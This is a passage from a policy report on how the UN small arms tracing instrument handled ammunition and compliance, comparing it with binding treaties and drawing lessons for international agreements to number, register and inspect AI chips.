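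Both measures are on the optional list. Sublot numbers would go first on the packaging, and on the cartridge only where feasible, so they might not help investigators who find empty cases on the ground. The objective would not cover the private dealer's cartridges.

Numbering individual cartridges also came up in the negotiations. SSAA, an Australian sport shooters' association, opposed marking individual cases, saying it would burden manufacturers and might affect people who reload them. An annex to the framework mentions laser marking, microscopic tags and chemical tags as possible ways to mark single rounds, but states specified that the annex implied no commitment. The 1999 experts had recommended marks for every small arms cartridge. It took governments 24 years to agree to consider something similar, and only for the ammunition they own.

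### The June 2025 meeting and a claim about civilian ammunition

States held a preparatory meeting on the framework in New York from 23 to 27 June 2025. They endorsed a template for voluntary national reports and encouraged each government to submit a first overview in 2026, with regular reports every two years from 2028. They also recommended reviewing the framework at a high-level meeting every six years, starting in 2027. After the first review, technical experts would hold two five-day meetings, whose possible topics include marking and tracing. All states accepted the outcome except Russia, which again disassociated itself.

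The lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which had attended the meeting, described it in an opinion article on AmmoLand, an American gun-rights site. According to the article, Mexico tried at the last minute to add wording on marking requirements "in line with" the framework's objectives. The association feared this looser phrase would open the way to rules on civilian ammunition, and credited the American delegation with keeping it out of the final report.

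The public documents are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. A speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Preparatory Meeting of States* (2025) shows that the United States and Mexico both spoke about the recommendations on each of the last two days, but it does not record what they said. The United Nations' *Draft report of the Preparatory Meeting of States* (2025) dates from five weeks before the meeting and leaves the recommendations blank. Even a final report without the Mexican phrase would not prove who removed it, since Mexico could have withdrawn it or several governments could have objected.

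In a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee that October, the United States (2025) welcomed the meeting and urged governments to work on the framework "within its specific remit". The statement does not mention civilian ammunition or Mexico, though a delegation worried about civilian ammunition might use that wording. The story is plausible, and its source attended the meeting but also lobbies for gun owners and had a reason to present it as a narrow escape.

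The article is wrong that the Mexican wording would have forced American manufacturers, retailers and gun owners to comply with a global regime, because a recommendation from a preparatory meeting for a voluntary framework could not have done that. States had also restricted the marking objective to government ammunition in 2023 and protected national ownership laws in the 2021 mandate. At most, the American delegation kept out a phrase that Mexico and others might have cited in later talks. That is still a plausible reason to object, since opponents had fought over one sentence in the Instrument's preamble in 2005 for much the same reason.

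### Did postponement work?

The exclusion has lasted in the narrow sense that the Instrument still does not cover ammunition. Within three years of the 2005 bargain, supporters asked for a tracing instrument for ammunition, and they still do not have one. Instead, after 18 years, they obtained an agreement in which tracing is one of fifteen objectives.

But states did return to the postponed question of ammunition in the 2023 framework. The United States, the main opponent in 2005, neither opposed the framework nor abstained on it, and in October 2025 it said it was "committed to implementing this framework". Several South American and African states considered it particularly important to include small-calibre ammunition, and they succeeded in getting it included.

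The change in subject probably contributed more to this than the passage of time. Bjertén notes that more than 100 states have had unplanned explosions at munitions sites over the last four decades. A government can want safer depots whatever it thinks of gun control, and better inventories also help it notice theft. Starting from this shared interest let supporters include lot numbers and records in an agreement that many governments wanted for other reasons. Supporters also left out civilian ammunition, which had been politically difficult for the United States. The effects of these two choices are hard to separate because states made both in the same negotiations.

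The delay hurt the investigators whom tracing was supposed to help. After a massacre like the one at Gatumba, they might now find more crates with useful lot numbers, if the ammunition came from government stocks and the buyers had asked for those numbers. They could send the numbers to China, Bulgaria and Serbia, but those governments have still not promised under either UN text to answer questions about a cartridge.

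## Has the political form weakened compliance?

The evidence is too weak for a firm answer. States report less reliably under the Instrument than under the legally binding Arms Trade Treaty, but the two groups of states differ in so many ways that the gap may have little to do with legal force. Evidence on marking and tracing is weaker still, because most of it comes from governments describing their own performance.

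### Preparations in late 2005

In the autumn of 2005, a few weeks before the General Assembly adopted the Instrument, the Small Arms Survey and three collaborators asked 37 governments in the Americas, Europe and southern Africa how they were preparing for it. Thirty replied. Most knew about the Instrument and said they would carry it out, but few described specific plans, and only a handful acknowledged that they needed to change their laws or practices. Many had not yet chosen a national contact point for tracing requests.

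These answers show a slow start rather than a failure to comply, because the commitments did not apply yet. The sample had large gaps. The researchers did not approach governments in Asia or the Middle East, and seven of the governments they did approach did not reply, including the United States and Italy, both major producers of small arms. Without a similar survey of governments preparing for a treaty, it is hard to know whether this start was unusually slow.

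The replies from southern Africa come closest to such a comparison. Governments there were busy with their own regional firearms protocol, a treaty in force since November 2004, and planned to consider the Instrument only in later, general reviews of their firearms laws. This may mean that officials deal with treaties first. But these governments had adopted the protocol in August 2001, more than four years before the Instrument, and were already setting up joint arrangements to carry it out, so they might have dealt with the protocol first even if it had been only politically binding.

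### Reports and marking since then

Governments promised to report every two years, and they usually combine this report with the one on the Programme of Action. The United Nations (2026) secretariat told the biennial meeting of June 2026 that 83 states had reported that year, down from a record 120 in 2018. The number was 96 in 2020, 90 in 2022 and 100 in 2024. The 2026 figure is 43 percent of the UN's 193 members, so 110 governments did not report as promised.

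They faced few consequences. At the opening of the same meeting, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, thanked the governments that had reported and stressed the importance of regular reporting by all, according to the United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026). The UN was so short of money that the meeting skipped its second day.

The share of reporting states that said they marked state-owned weapons rose from 81 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2026, but the number of states saying so fell from 81 to about 74 because fewer states reported. If the states that stopped reporting were mostly those that did not mark their weapons, the share could have risen without any more states marking theirs. There was some real progress, though, because seven states that had answered "no" to a question on marking practices in 2024 answered "yes" in 2026.

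Suriname shows how slow the work can be. It voted for the Instrument in October 2005 and has never joined the Firearms Protocol. In June 2026, its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the government was still working on legal provisions for marking firearms. A treaty obligation might have made this a higher priority. However, Suriname also stressed how much it valued outside help with legislation and storage, which suggests that a lack of staff and money was part of the problem.

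Of the 83 reporting states, 69 said they had tracing procedures and 54 said they cooperated with Interpol on tracing. The presentation did not include a count of national contact points, although a tracing request is unlikely to succeed if the requesting state does not know where to send it. Having a procedure does not show that officials use it, and only 22 states supplied any data on their traces.

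### The 1,740 tracing requests

UNODA's *Disarmament Yearbook* (2025) has the most detailed figures on what happens to tracing requests. They cover 2022 and 2023 and come from reports that states submitted in 2024. Of the 100 states that reported, only 21 had collected data on international tracing requests. These 21 recorded 1,740 requests, of which 1,419 (82 percent) received a response and 1,086 (62 percent) led to a successful trace.

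UNODA says the 62 percent success rate was "primarily driven by efficient tracing operations in Jamaica and Burkina Faso". The rate would be impressive for a voluntary system that depends on old paperwork in other countries if it were typical of all 21 countries. But UNODA does not publish the numbers for those two, so nobody can calculate the rate for the other 19 from the totals.

Without Jamaica and Burkina Faso, the success rate could be much lower. If, for illustration, those two countries made half of the 1,740 requests and 90 percent of theirs succeeded, they would account for 783 of the successful traces. The other 19 states would then have 303 successes from 870 requests, or 35 percent. If the two countries made a smaller share of the requests, the rate for the other states would be closer to the published one.

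Jamaica succeeded even though its delegate had predicted in 2005 that the Instrument would do little to stem the illicit trade. Its success is hard to credit to the Instrument alone, because Jamaica, like Burkina Faso, is a party to the Firearms Protocol, which legally obliges other parties to respond. The published figures do not show which countries answered. If many of the replies came from the United States, which has stayed outside the Protocol, they would be good evidence that a state can cooperate well without a treaty, but little could be learned about the effect of the political form if most came from other parties to the Protocol.

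International tracing also seems to be a small part of what police do with illicit weapons. In the same national reports, states said they collected 860,000 weapons in 2022 and 2023 and traced 41 percent of them, or about 350,000. The 1,086 successful international traces amount to about 0.3 percent of that number. Most of the other traces were presumably checks against a country's own records, though some governments may have traced weapons abroad without reporting how often.

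Later figures are harder to interpret. According to the United Nations presentation, the number of requests states issued rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the number they received rose by 200 percent. If every government reported, the two totals would roughly match, because each request one state sends is received by another. The difference therefore shows how incomplete the data are. So few states supply numbers that a single busy police force could also change the trend by starting or stopping its reporting.

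The secretariat gave a match rate of 42 percent for 2024 and 47 percent for 2025, with some categories as low as 6 percent. It presented this as an improvement, but both years are well below the 62 percent for 2022–2023. If UNODA measured all three the same way, the rate fell by about 20 points and then partly recovered. The fall is not necessarily bad news, because police who used to request traces only in promising cases may now request them for most of the guns they seize, which would lower the match rate but increase the number of successful traces.

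A failed trace is also weak evidence that a government broke its promise, because the country of manufacture may be willing to help but have no serial number to look up. In a UN study of weapons with damaged marks, 90 percent of the states that responded had seized guns whose marks someone had removed.

### How the treaties compare

The Arms Trade Treaty has a better reporting rate than the Instrument. Each party must report its arms exports and imports by 31 May every year. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, found that 70 of the 115 parties required to report on 2025, or 61 percent, had done so by late August. Only 41 percent of the 115 had met the deadline, and 30 percent of the reports were not public.

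That rate has been fairly steady. When Nijs counts only the reports in hand at the first annual conference after each year, the rate for 2017 onward stays between 54 and 64 percent. Parties have by now submitted 87 percent of the reports due on 2015, but that figure isn't comparable with 61 percent because many reports arrive years late. Reporting under the Instrument has been less stable, falling from 62 percent of UN members in 2018 to 43 percent in 2026.

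| | Tracing Instrument | Arms Trade Treaty | Firearms Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political | Treaty | Treaty |
| Membership | All 193 UN members | 118 states | 126 states and the EU |
| Latest reporting | 83 reports in 2026 (43%) | 70 of 115 annual reports on 2025 (61%) | 27 questionnaires by May 2024 |

The ranking depends partly on whether one compares percentages or numbers of reports. The treaty has the higher percentage, but more states reported under the Instrument in 2026 than sent the treaty's latest annual report. Seventy reports would cover only 36 percent of UN members. For learning what governments are doing worldwide, a mediocre response rate among all states may be more useful than a higher rate among a smaller group.

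The Firearms Protocol is a closer comparison in subject, because its duties on marking, records and tracing overlap heavily with the Instrument's. The UN Treaty Collection listed 126 parties, including the EU, before Qatar became the 127th in March 2026. But there is much less information on how well the parties comply.

States set up a system to review the Protocol and its parent convention on organized crime only about six years ago. Each country answers a questionnaire, and other governments then review its answers. By 15 May 2024, UNODC, the UN office that serves the treaties, had received 27 questionnaires on the Protocol, and no country had completed a review (UNODC 2024). The questionnaires came from about 22 percent of the parties, but this is not a true reporting rate because groups of countries start the review at different times.

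Progress since then has been slight. Tennant (2026), writing before the convention's conference in October, found that only Estonia, Israel, Italy and Canada had finished the first of four stages. Israel and Canada are not parties to the Firearms Protocol, so only two of its 127 parties had finished that stage. Even in the paper's most hopeful projection, which Tennant calls crude, the process would take more than 30 years to reach 70 percent completion. A binding duty therefore does not guarantee that anyone will check whether states have carried it out.

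The Protocol's legal remedies are also weaker than they look. A party can take a dispute with another party to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but parties can opt out of this when they join. The Dutch government's treaty database shows that at least ten have, including China, Algeria, Cuba and Ethiopia. Some parties have also qualified their other duties. Guatemala, for example, said it would need a request for judicial assistance before sharing information that individuals had given it in confidence. The Instrument has a similar exception for confidentiality.

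### Why the comparison cannot isolate legal form

The most obvious problem with comparing compliance under the Instrument and under a treaty is that states choose whether to join a treaty, while the Instrument applies to all UN members. A government that joins a treaty has usually decided that it can accept the rules, and it may already follow most of them. If it then complies, the reason could be this earlier willingness rather than the treaty's legal force.

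*Status of Participation* (Solmirano 2026) reports that 93 percent of European states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty but only 23 percent of Asian ones. Reporting under the Instrument is particularly low in Asia and the Pacific, so having few Asian members probably raises the treaty's reporting rate. Membership in the Americas probably has the opposite effect, because 81 percent of states there belong to the treaty even though reporting under the Instrument is also low in Latin America and the Caribbean. A fairer comparison would take only the treaty's 118 parties and count how many report under each agreement.

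The treaty report is also narrower. It is an annual account of arms exports and imports, while the Instrument's report, due every two years, covers marking, record-keeping, tracing, weapons destruction and much else. A ministry that already compiles export licences may find the treaty report easier to write. The number of reports submitted is also a poor measure of whether states mark weapons or answer tracing requests.

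Some governments want to comply but lack the trained staff, engraving machines or databases. At the June 2026 meeting, the Caribbean Community said limited capacity was a major challenge for many of its members. States asked for help mostly with marking, record-keeping and tracing, the main subjects of the Instrument. A legal obligation would not have provided the staff, machines or databases, though it might have made it easier to persuade donors or a finance ministry to pay for them.

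Funding does not depend simply on legal form. The ATT Secretariat (2026) reports that the Arms Trade Treaty's trust fund has paid for 119 projects to help states implement the treaty. The Firearms Protocol is also a treaty, but the office that supports it had no dedicated posts in the UN's regular budget and no predictable funding, according to a second report by UNODC (2024). Governments in the Western Balkans have a regional plan for controlling small arms, backed by a trust fund worth $31 million. SEESAC, the UN-backed body that coordinates the plan, says the fund supported nine projects in 2025. If marking improves in that region, money and the wish to align with EU rules may explain more of the improvement than the legal status of any UN text.

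Review procedures differ as well. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty meet every year, and the secretariat shows them a chart of who has reported. States discuss the Instrument every two years, and the Protocol's review has stalled. The Arms Trade Treaty and the Protocol are both legally binding, so the difference between them suggests that regular attention matters at least as much as legal force, although two treaties are a very small sample.

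Finally, most states have several overlapping commitments. When a party to both the Protocol and a regional convention marks its rifles, it also complies with the Instrument, and no report can show which of the three agreements led it to do so. A better test would follow the same states before and after they joined the Protocol, as China did in January 2024, and compare them with states that stayed out. This test would still be imperfect because governments often change their laws to prepare for joining, so some of the treaty's effect would appear before it applied.

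### When wide membership is worth more than better compliance

The data are not enough to measure the effect of legal form, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how large that effect would need to be. Suppose police seize 1,000 illicit rifles and need records from three holders to trace each one: the country of manufacture, the country that imported the rifle and the country where a dealer sold it. Under a political text that covers every state, assume each holder has a 0.8 probability of both having a usable record and supplying it, independently of the others.

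The countries of manufacture supply records for 800 of the 1,000 rifles. The importing countries can continue the trace for 640 of those, and the dealers' countries can complete it for 512. Each step succeeds for 80 percent of the rifles that reach it, but only about 51 percent of all traces succeed (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

Now suppose states negotiate a treaty instead, and its parties take it more seriously and supply 90 percent of the records. If every state joined, the police would complete 729 traces. But if the country that made half of the rifles stays out and refuses to help, the police cannot trace any of those 500 rifles through its records, and they complete about 364 traces of the other 500. The overall success rate falls to 36 percent, even though the treaty's members comply better.

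| Invented scenario | Successful traces |
|---|---|
| Political text, all states supply 80% of records | 51% |
| Treaty, parties supply 90%, producer of half the rifles refuses | 36% |
| Treaty, parties supply 90%, producer of a fifth of the rifles refuses | 58% |
| Political text, others supply 80%, producer of half the rifles refuses | 26% |
| Both texts, treaty parties supply 90%, producer of half the rifles stays outside the treaty but supplies 80% | 69% |

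With these rates, the treaty does better than the universal text only if its parties hold the records for more than about 70 percent of the rifles (0.512 ÷ 0.729). That threshold depends heavily on how well states keep political commitments. If they supplied only 60 percent of the records, traces under the universal text would succeed about 22 percent of the time, and a treaty covering 30 percent of the rifles would match that rate. A narrow treaty is the better choice when states mostly ignore political commitments, or when the countries that stay out make few of the weapons.

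The relevant share also varies by country. A treaty could cover 90 percent of the world's rifle production and still be nearly useless to a government if smugglers in its country buy from the one large producer outside the treaty. Import marks would help such a government a little.

The fourth row of the table shows the main weakness in the case for a universal political text. A producer can join the consensus and then refuse every request, perhaps citing national security. Its membership then adds nothing, and the other members still comply less than they would under a treaty. A country outside a treaty may also help because its police want help in return. If the absent producer in the second row supplied 40 percent of the records instead of none, the treaty's success rate would rise to about 53 percent, slightly better than the universal text. Wide membership is valuable only if it makes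 reluctant producers answer more often than they would have anyway.

The example is simpler than real tracing. Records are often lost together, as when a war destroys a country's archives, and many weapons pass through more than three sets of hands. But the example helps explain why supporters of a treaty did not necessarily lose much by accepting a political text alongside the Firearms Protocol in 2005. The result is closest to the table's last row if the United States, Russia and other producers outside the Protocol answer most tracing requests, and much worse if they do not. No published figures show how often they answer.

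## How far would states accept duties for each individual AI chip?

States would probably agree to put a unique identifier on every new AI chip and to keep their own records of who owns it. They would be far more reluctant to hand those records to an international body or let foreign inspectors check them. Yet an agreement between rivals would need both, because each side would want to know how many chips the other had.

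This forecast is partly guesswork, because states have not negotiated a tracing agreement for AI chips and the researchers who have designed one mostly borrow from nuclear arms control. Any lesson from the Instrument is therefore inferred from how governments treated rifles, and chips differ from rifles in ways that sometimes change the forecast.

### What the proposals ask for

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement in which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier. Each state reports the number, locations, specifications and identifiers of its chips to an international organization, and keeps this information up to date. It does the same for the machines that make the chips. Chips suited to data centers may be kept only at certain kinds of site, such as factories, data centers and storage facilities, or be in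 transit for a limited time. Inspectors pick identifiers at random from a site's declared list and ask the operator to show them those chips. Baker described the agreement to show that such checks could mostly use methods that states had already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials, not to recommend it.

Random checks work well when only large-scale cheating is worthwhile. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Each identifier that inspectors pick has a 1 percent chance of belonging to a missing chip. If they check 300, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). If the operator had moved only 100 chips, the same sample would have about a 26 percent chance of revealing it, but so few chips would add little to a country's capacity.

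*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described an international chip registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and auditors could use the ledger to find out where chips had gone missing and who was responsible. The paper left open how to add a physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea was a "physically unclonable function", which uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint. Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagreed about which of the paper's policies would be desirable, so the registry is better read as an option than as a joint recommendation.

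Later proposals added detail. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give each company a reason to check its customers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combined a global registry with identity checks on buyers, as part of a system for pausing the largest AI training runs.

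The strictest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its register would list the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in monitored facilities, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". Governments would have to give the treaty's monitoring body at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within their own country. They could not destroy chips without supervision, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction.

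Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, were less ambitious. They looked for checks on American exports that could begin within about a year, covering where the chips are, who uses them and for what. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. They add that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements.

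### Comparing the duties with those for rifles

In 2005, governments accepted cheap duties at home for rifles but resisted those that were expensive or exposed their data. If they treated chips the same way, the outcome might look roughly like this.

| Duty for AI chips | Closest counterpart in the Instrument | Likely response, judging by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier at manufacture | Unique mark on each new weapon | Accept |
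| National ownership records | Records for at least 20 or 30 years | Accept, perhaps for a shorter period |
| Answers to other states' questions | Tracing, with exceptions | Accept, with a security exemption |
| Checks at import | Import marks "to the extent possible" | Qualify |
| Inventory of existing chips | Government stocks "duly marked" | Set a low standard |
| Advance notice of transfers | None | Resist |
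| International registry | None, because states kept their own records | Refuse |
| Inspections | None | Refuse |

**Identifiers** may be harder to agree on than the first row implies. Filing the serial number off a rifle stops the trace, but the police can see that the number is gone. A government cheating on a chip agreement would want its false identifiers to look genuine. One way to identify and locate a chip remotely is to store a secret cryptographic key inside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

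Letting each government choose how to mark rifles works because the country of manufacture usually wants to be able to read its own marks. But a rival would have to trust a chip's identifier without relying on the government that issued it, so the parties would probably need to agree on a common technical standard and a way to test it, which governments did not have to do for rifles.

National records should be easier. Chips become outdated within a few years, so nobody would need to keep records for decades to trace old ones. The companies involved are also large and already track expensive products. But the draft treaty's 14-day notice is a different kind of duty. The Instrument does not require a government to tell anyone before it moves a rifle, and an army would have reason to object to announcing where its computers were going.

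Cost was the main objection to import marks on rifles, but it is a much weaker objection for chips. A leading AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and would already have an identifier, so the importer would only have to read and report it. If this cost $100, it would add about 0.3 percent to the price of a $30,000 chip. A more serious problem is that smugglers do not report their imports. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that governments can search customs data for suspicious shipments without another state's permission, but that a country can evade such searches by making its own chips.

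Like the old rifles in government armories, many existing chips may lack secure identifiers, and someone would have to count them where they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could declare their chips and let inspectors count them and install cameras. The draft treaty makes an allowance for chips without a serial number through the phrase "where available", much as the Instrument did for imported weapons.

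The problem of existing stock would shrink faster for chips than it has for rifles. A rifle made before 2005 may still work in 2050. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year after an agreement took effect, chips made before the agreement would be only an eighth of the total after three years, even if none were retired. Governments might therefore accept a weak rule for old chips without undermining the agreement, provided that production kept growing and the rule for new chips was strict.

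The registry and inspections would be the hardest duties to get states to accept. Berkol's common register of weapons failed in the tracing talks, and chip registries raise the same worry about who sees the data. Sastry and colleagues ask how an oppressive government might misuse the information. They also warn that a related policy, collecting reports on how companies use their computing power, would create an unusually attractive target for spies.

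Most designers of AI agreements nevertheless consider inspections necessary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible with current methods, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. The obstacle is therefore mainly political. Wasil and colleagues observe that governments may see inspections as a threat to their privacy and sovereignty.

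Security exemptions could undo an otherwise strict agreement. A national security clause like the one in the Instrument would probably attract wide support, including from governments with military data centers. But a rival could then place its most important chips in its own military data centers and lawfully decline to discuss them.

### Where the comparison with guns fails

Chips are easier to track than rifles. Many countries make small arms, but Belfield notes that some steps in the production of advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, which makes it possible to count chips before they spread. Most also end up in data centers, where they need a lot of electricity and specialized cooling, so they are harder to hide than a rifle, which can be kept in a home for years.

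AI chips would also be much harder than guns to produce illegally. People can make untraceable "ghost guns" at home from kits or with a 3D printer. To make "ghost chips" outside the registry, an outsider would need a factory, and Sastry and colleagues think one for chips anywhere near the state of the art would be very difficult to build. A registered factory might still underreport its output, but inspectors could look for this by monitoring its machines or its purchases of materials.

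A registry of chip owners would miss people who use the chips remotely. A company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so a prohibited customer could use chips from abroad even if every chip were at its declared address. This problem hardly matters for guns, because someone has to hold a rifle to fire it. An agreement about who may use chips would also need information about cloud customers.

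The most important difference is what governments want to know. Police trace a rifle after they have found it, and they can often solve the case without knowing how many rifles the other country owns. If two rivals agreed to limit their AI capacity, each would need to know the other's total. A government that suspects a hidden data center has no serial numbers to ask about, so its rival could answer every tracing request promptly and truthfully while breaking the limit.

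Random checks of declared chips would not reveal the hidden ones either. Suppose a country has 950,000 working chips and declares only 800,000. Inspectors could examine every chip on its list and find nothing missing. They would need production and trade records to notice the gap. If foreign manufacturers had reported shipping it one million chips, and it could show that it had destroyed 50,000, it should have 950,000 left. The country would then need to explain the 150,000 missing from its declaration.

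This calculation shows why the stricter proposals need several duties at once. Without reports from manufacturers, nobody knows how many chips to expect, and a government could claim to have scrapped the missing ones if nobody supervised their destruction. The Instrument's duties depend less on one another, since a good serial number helps the police even if the importing country hasn't added its own mark. States negotiating over chips could therefore do more damage by removing a single duty than they did in 2005.

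The calculation also depends on the country's own chip factories reporting honestly. Foreign manufacturers know what they have sold to China, for example, but not what Chinese factories make. Inspectors would need access to those factories, and China would presumably want similar access to information about American chips.

Nuclear arms control gives some reason to think states would disclose where their chips are, but it also shows that such disclosures can be incomplete. Baker points out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But inspections that focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to find secret ones. In three of the four countries where international inspectors investigated undeclared facilities, they began mainly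 because of tips from intelligence agencies. A chip agreement would probably also depend on satellites, informants and spies to find anything governments did not declare.

The nuclear examples show that states can accept intrusive checks when the stakes are high enough, which weakens any prediction based only on small arms. But states agreed to those checks after seeing what nuclear weapons could do. Baker thought in 2023 that governments were probably less willing to accept the burden of such checks for AI, though this might change as the risks became more pressing.

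### American tracking rules and China's objections

The United States is close to requiring some tracking of exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require security measures that help detect illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an operator could move chips before the auditors came. The criticism is fair because the sampling calculation works only if the operator cannot prepare for the visit.

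The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its chances were good. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled his support for a group of chip bills the day before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills, including this one, to the annual defense package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Another of the three would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months.

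Industry objections to tracking have become less convincing. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

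Nvidia then took a partial step on its own, announcing on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence if they rent out its chips. The tool lets them prove each chip's identity and location. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Commerce Department audits use its records. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

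Nvidia's location tool makes duties for each chip look more practical, but only for certain purposes. Its best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to an estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also notes that Nvidia gave no start date. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, though it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, across the strait in Malaysia. The tool cannot show which building a chip is in, so it would not replace an inspector.

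These measures apply to chips abroad. The committee's text covers products exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and Nvidia's new requirement exempts American cloud companies. So the United States has shown that it wants to know where other countries' chips are, but not that it would declare its own. Countries that import chips could complain, as Jamaica did about small arms, that the producers were accepting too little of the burden.

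China has objected to tracking that the United States could control. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip sold in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but any government might worry about equipment that reports to a rival's export control office.

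This objection applies to some duties more than others. A serial number sends no signal, and an inspector can read it without connecting the chip to a foreign server. Inspections have their own security risks, but China might accept numbered chips and jointly tested inspection equipment while refusing remote location checks. If so, low-tech methods would be easier to negotiate than the on-chip mechanisms that American lawmakers prefer.

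### Current diplomacy

Governments were discussing AI agreements in several places in late 2026, but the reported results included no duty to number, count or declare chips. After an American–Chinese summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

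The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. An unwritten understanding is weaker than the Instrument because each government can later describe it differently.

Only six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a written commitment of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. The Instrument also qualifies its commitments, but it at least applies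 to the main producers of the weapons it covers.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Instrument covered a much narrower subject, but it took more than three years from the first expert meeting to adoption and still has no independent oversight. A UN framework of general principles on AI could meet the deadline, but it would be unlikely to contain detailed duties for chips.

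### Which forum and which legal form?

A UN consensus text on chips would probably look like the Instrument. States might promise to ensure that manufacturers number their chips, to keep national records, and to answer questions about smuggled chips unless national security prevented it. Smugglers can send chips through third countries, so it would still help investigators if every government named an office to contact. But any large state could block a registry or inspections, and rivals would learn little from the text about each other's capacity.

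The UN would also have a problem with chips that it did not have with rifles, because TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would oppose any arrangement that treated it as a state. The American companies that design the chips could supply some of the records, because they know what they ordered and to whom they sold it. Inspectors would still need access to the factories if governments wanted to be sure the records were complete.

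Belfield prefers a treaty among chip-producing states. The essential parties would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies dominate different stages of production. A small group can often agree on stricter rules than the whole UN, as the regional firearms treaties did on some kinds of mark. These states already cooperate on export controls and could require manufacturers to report every chip. Taiwan's status would complicate the drafting, but its government could make parallel commitments.

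The producers disagree on some things. One of the American bills would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, which suggests that Congress does not expect them to do so without pressure. Belfield acknowledges that large importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent rules that other countries wrote for them, and that China could see the treaty as hostile.

Belfield hopes to attract countries outside the group by selling advanced chips only to those that accept the safeguards. This would give many importers a strong reason to join, which supporters of a small arms treaty could never offer. The approach is less promising for China. If Congress bans sales of the best chips, American negotiators could not offer them in return for Chinese cooperation during the ban, and Chinese companies would have more reason to make their own. A treaty without China could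 reduce smuggling, but it would not reveal what Chinese factories produced.

A **US–China agreement** is the only one of these options that could directly limit what the two rivals do. Neither government would have to satisfy 191 others, but each would have to reveal more than governments did in 2005. Agreement is therefore unlikely unless both come to fear uncontrolled AI development more than espionage. Even then, they would need other producers to report exports, because otherwise either could buy chips elsewhere.

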